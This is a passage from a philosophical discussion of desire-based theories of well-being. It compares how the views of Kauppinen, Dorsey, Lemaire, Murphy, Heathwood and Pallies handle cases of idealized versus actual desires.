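In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen draws on Hume and Adam Smith to give Enoch a different answer. He argues that people who act on every uncorrected desire soon run into trouble by their own standards, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or broken marriages. They learn to distrust desires formed in some conditions and to defer to those formed in others. On this view, an ideal point of view is one that most reliably avoids such trouble. Where a person's own interests are concerned, it involves gathering information, considering the effects on future desires, and making one's desires more coherent. People can see the point of this without believing in independent facts about value.

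Kauppinen applies the same method to morality and art, which raise other problems, such as conflict and boredom. He thinks Sobel's reply, by contrast, justifies at most one aspect of an idealized account of well-being.

Kauppinen's view also corrects a flaw in Railton's formula. Suppose that a man's desire to win races keeps him healthy by getting him out running every morning, but that winning would bring him publicity he would hate. His idealized self would want him to want to win. Read literally, Railton's formula then implies that winning is good for him. Kauppinen distinguishes between endorsing an attitude and merely approving of someone's having it. He imagines a case in which admiring Kim Jong-un would save a hundred lives, and points out that this wouldn't make Kim admirable. An ideal subject who endorses a desire must favour the person's successfully acting on it. The runner's idealized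 self is glad that he wants to win but doesn't favour his winning, so the desire is useful even though winning isn't good for him.

Kauppinen still relies on an ideal adviser and says that the corrections, taken to the limit, define the prudential point of view. His reason for idealizing doesn't seem to require going that far. Ruth's love of the Sabbath causes her no trouble, so losing it would solve no problem. If we corrected people's desires only as far as their troubles required, we would change the desires of the woman with the sweetheart and leave most learned desires alone. We would also leave Agnes's desires alone because she is content, and anyone who thinks something has gone wrong with them will say that Kauppinen's test should apply before desires cause trouble.

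### Removing desires without adding any

Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked the different roles it can play. Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, explains that Dorsey's theory has two parts. The first connects a person's good with what they value, and counts only what the actual person values. The second explains what it is to value something. Being drawn to something counts as valuing it only if the person would still be drawn to it after fully considering the ways it might be, and would also be drawn to it if their attitudes were minimally coherent. Dorsey requires coherence because it can be unclear what people with conflicting attitudes ultimately value.

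Information can therefore rule out one of Ruth's desires but can't make anything new good for her. Chess isn't good for her, because she has no attitude toward it that could pass the test. The woman gains nothing from marrying her sweetheart. Someone who has no wish to eat pineapple is a harder case for Dorsey, although he could say that she values pleasant tastes and that pineapple has one.

The theory has less appealing results for people whose strongest desires would fail the test. If Ruth would lose her desire for the Sabbath on full consideration, keeping it isn't good for her, and nothing takes its place. On Railton's account, chess would at least be good for her. Dorsey avoids imposing goods that are alien to people, but his theory may leave them with few goods at all, especially if what they care about most rests on a mistake.

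### Counting what people actually want

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the simplest desire theory against what he describes as a consensus in favour of hypothetical desires. Lemaire describes how Murphy, Heathwood and Hubin handle simple mistakes by counting only underived desires, which are much like the ones Hubin calls basic. A thirsty man who is about to drink petrol by mistake has an underived desire to quench his thirst but none for petrol, so the theory can explain why drinking it would do him no good without appealing to an idealized self.

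Murphy puts "our deep, actual desires—whatever those happen to be" beyond criticism where well-being is concerned. This protects Ruth's Sabbath, all five of Helen's intrinsic desires, and the desire of the woman with the sweetheart, if she wants to be his wife for its own sake and not only as a way of being happy. Hubin, as Sobel explains him, suggests that when something disappoints people, it is a sign that they never intrinsically desired it. That is sometimes plausible, since people misread their own wishes, but others want a thing for itself and then stop wanting it. A theorist who treats every disappointment as proof that there was no intrinsic desire is protecting the theory from counterexamples.

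Heathwood adds that a thing benefits someone only if they desire it when they get it, so a person who wants fame today gains nothing if it comes tomorrow, when they no longer want it. On this view, once the woman is unhappily married and has stopped wanting the marriage, it isn't good for her. By then she knows what the marriage is like, so Heathwood doesn't need to imagine a better-informed version of her. The same condition gives the right result about pineapple if we ask what the woman who refuses it would want while eating it.

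The condition removes mistakes that experience would correct, but some people never have the relevant experience. Helen could live in a spotless flat for forty years without learning that her grandmother's kitchen was usually a mess. Murphy and Heathwood would both have to say that the clean floors were good for her all that time, though she would probably disagree if she found out.

Lemaire thinks that Heathwood's condition excludes too much. He argues that people benefit from becoming confident that they will get what they want, even if they never get it. He also imagines Peter, who wants his relatives to esteem him and falsely believes that they do. Lemaire says that if the relatives start to think better of Peter but still don't esteem him, his situation has improved although his desire remains unsatisfied. Heathwood has answers to both points. Confidence is pleasant, and most people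 want pleasant experiences for their own sake. Esteem comes in degrees, so Peter's desire is probably already satisfied in part.

### Should an uninformed enthusiasm count?

Lemaire's main case is a young man who passionately wants to become a philosopher. He has no clear idea of what the career involves and gets annoyed when anyone tries to explain it. If he were able to consider it properly, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist. According to Lemaire, Sobel has to say that political activism is good for the young man and philosophy isn't. Dorsey has to say that neither is, because the young man doesn't want to be an activist and would stop wanting to be a philosopher. Lemaire thinks philosophy is good for the young man as long as he wants it.

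Lemaire's argument appeals to what is wrong with paternalism. He accepts a strict version of the alienation constraint and adds a No-Rejection requirement, on which whatever matters to someone is part of their good. It would be objectionable to treat the young man's enthusiasm as counting for nothing, and Lemaire thinks the most natural explanation is that we would be neglecting something good for him. He admits that this won't persuade objectivists, who treat the nature of well-being and the legitimacy of paternalism as separate questions.

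Subjectivists needn't accept it either. Lemaire doubts that respect could require us to take account of something that isn't good for a person. But if a woman wants to give her savings to strangers for their sake, it would be disrespectful to stop her, even if she gains nothing. We can owe it to people to respect their plans even when those plans don't benefit them.

Lemaire has a better argument about learning. People who come to know wine enjoy being surprised, changing their minds and growing out of what first attracted them. Part of what is good about the start of a love affair is how little the lovers know about each other. A single fully informed verdict seems the wrong way to assess these things, and it would be harsh to say that, because we later moved on, the first music we loved wasn't good for us. This is an objection to using informed desires as a filter. It is a weaker objection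 to Railton, because A+ can want A to be ignorant at the right moments and to enjoy finding things out.

Lemaire still lets us criticize desires that conflict with one another or depend on so poor an understanding that disappointment is likely. He says the drug a former addict craves is good for the addict to some extent, but the craving conflicts with so much else that a life without it would be better. Since people's desires change, as Agnes's might, we should compare whole stretches of life and include the burden of changing.

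Suppose, with invented numbers, that the young man's enthusiasm for philosophy would last three years and be worth 8 a year to him. For the thirty years after that, a career in philosophy would be worth 1 a year and a career in politics 6 a year. If his family pushes him into politics now, his resentment will make the first three years worth only 2 each.

| What happens | First three years | Next thirty years | Total |
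|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes a philosopher and stays one | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| His family pushes him into politics now | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| He studies philosophy, then changes his mind | 24 | 180 | 204 |

The best course is to let him find out for himself, unless starting in politics three years late would lower his total by more than 18. Lemaire recommends something similar, which is to discourage the young man indirectly by helping him discover what the job is like. The sums also make it doubtful that the career is what benefits him. In the last row he never becomes a philosopher, and the 24 comes from his excitement, his studies and his picture of himself. A critic can say that these, rather than the career, were good for him.

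### Pleasure instead of information

Daniel Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, changes which attitudes determine what is good or bad for a person. On his view, a person's attitude makes something good for them if and only if they are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for them if and only if they are disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares caused someone to feel pleasure but the experience didn't represent solar flares, that person wouldn't be taking pleasure in them.

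Pallies illustrates the view with three violinists who perform at a party and never learn whether the guests were listening. Newbie expects no attention and would be delighted to have it. Diva takes attention for granted and would hate to be without it. Paycheck cares only about her fee. Pallies judges that attention is very good for Newbie but matters little to Diva, while inattention is very bad for Diva but matters little to Newbie. Newbie and Diva would both prefer to have the attention, so their dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure can explain the difference, but a bare preference can't.

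The theory counts the attention itself as good for Newbie, even if she would feel just as much pleasure without it, so it isn't hedonism. This helps explain the case of the composer who wants her music to outlive her. She presumably benefits if people keep playing it after she dies, since she takes pleasure in the idea, even though she won't hear it.

Pallies's test also gives plausible results for Ruth without appealing to an idealized self. She has no disposition to take pleasure in chess, so her attitudes don't make being a strong player good for her. They do make keeping the Sabbath good for her, because she loves it. The woman who refuses pineapple is already disposed to enjoy it, although she doesn't know this. It is less clear whether Martin, who would enjoy atonal quartets only after training, is disposed to enjoy them now. That depends on how much a person can change before we say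 that they have acquired a new disposition rather than used an old one.

Mistakes are a problem for Pallies too. He allows that people can take pleasure in things that don't exist, as when someone enjoys imagining a flying car. The woman who daydreams happily about her sweetheart therefore takes pleasure in marrying him, which seems to make the marriage good for her in one respect. Once married, she would take displeasure in it, which makes it bad for her. Pallies can weigh the two, and the years of misery would surely outweigh the earlier pleasure. But Sobel would say that her daydreams shouldn't count at all, since they aren't about the marriage as it would really be.

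Pallies explains only how attitudes affect well-being and leaves open whether knowledge or achievement might be good for people regardless of their attitudes. If achievement is good in this way, Ruth's chess could be good for her after all, and she could again complain of alienation.

### What removing less costs

The table shows how these views apply to four things, on the assumption that Ruth would lose her love of the Sabbath if she knew everything. It leaves out Kauppinen's view because the results depend on how far he takes the corrections.

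| View | Sabbath, which only Ruth wants | Chess, which only Ruth-Plus wants | Marriage to the sweetheart | Pineapple, before the first bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railton's formula | Not good | Good | Not good | Good |
| Desires both actual and informed | Not good | Not good | Not good | Good only as a pleasant taste |
| Simple desire theory | Good | Not good | Good if she wants it for itself | Good only as a pleasant taste |
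| Simple theory with the timing condition | Good | Not good | Not good once she stops wanting it | Good if she wants it while eating |
| Every present enthusiasm counts | Good | Not good | Good now, not later | Not good until she wants it |
| Hedonic subjectivism | Good | Not good | Partly good, mostly bad | Good |

Only Railton's formula makes the chess good for Ruth, so each of the others avoids the clearest case of an alien good. Their main difficulty is the marriage case, which is hardest for the views that discard the least. Heathwood's condition seems to offer the best tradeoff of these. It handles the marriage case, still counts the Sabbath as a good, and gives up only the claim that people like Helen are worse off for mistakes they never discover.

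If we adopt any of the views based on actual desires, we can no longer criticize a contented person's aims. If serving the fraudulent healer frustrates none of the man's desires, he is doing well by Murphy's standard, and by Heathwood's too as long as he never learns the truth.

Relying on actual desires doesn't remove every kind of alienation, either. Suppose a painless procedure would replace Ruth's love of the Sabbath with a love of chess, and she would satisfy her new desire more often and more fully than the old one. If her well-being depends on how many strong desires she satisfies over her life, the procedure would be good for her. But Ruth would be horrified at the suggestion, for much the same reasons that she rejected Ruth-Plus.

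A theorist could count only a person's present desires. But then nothing would favour an education whose rewards Ben can't yet want, or the love of teaching that a retired dancer will discover. Lemaire can at least count the frustration of Ruth's present wish to go on keeping the Sabbath against the procedure. Heathwood can't, because Ruth would no longer have the wish when it went unsatisfied. Even on Lemaire's view, thirty years of happy tournaments might outweigh that frustration. Ruth's life would still differ in one important way from the one Ruth-Plus wanted for her, because she would enjoy playing on Saturdays.
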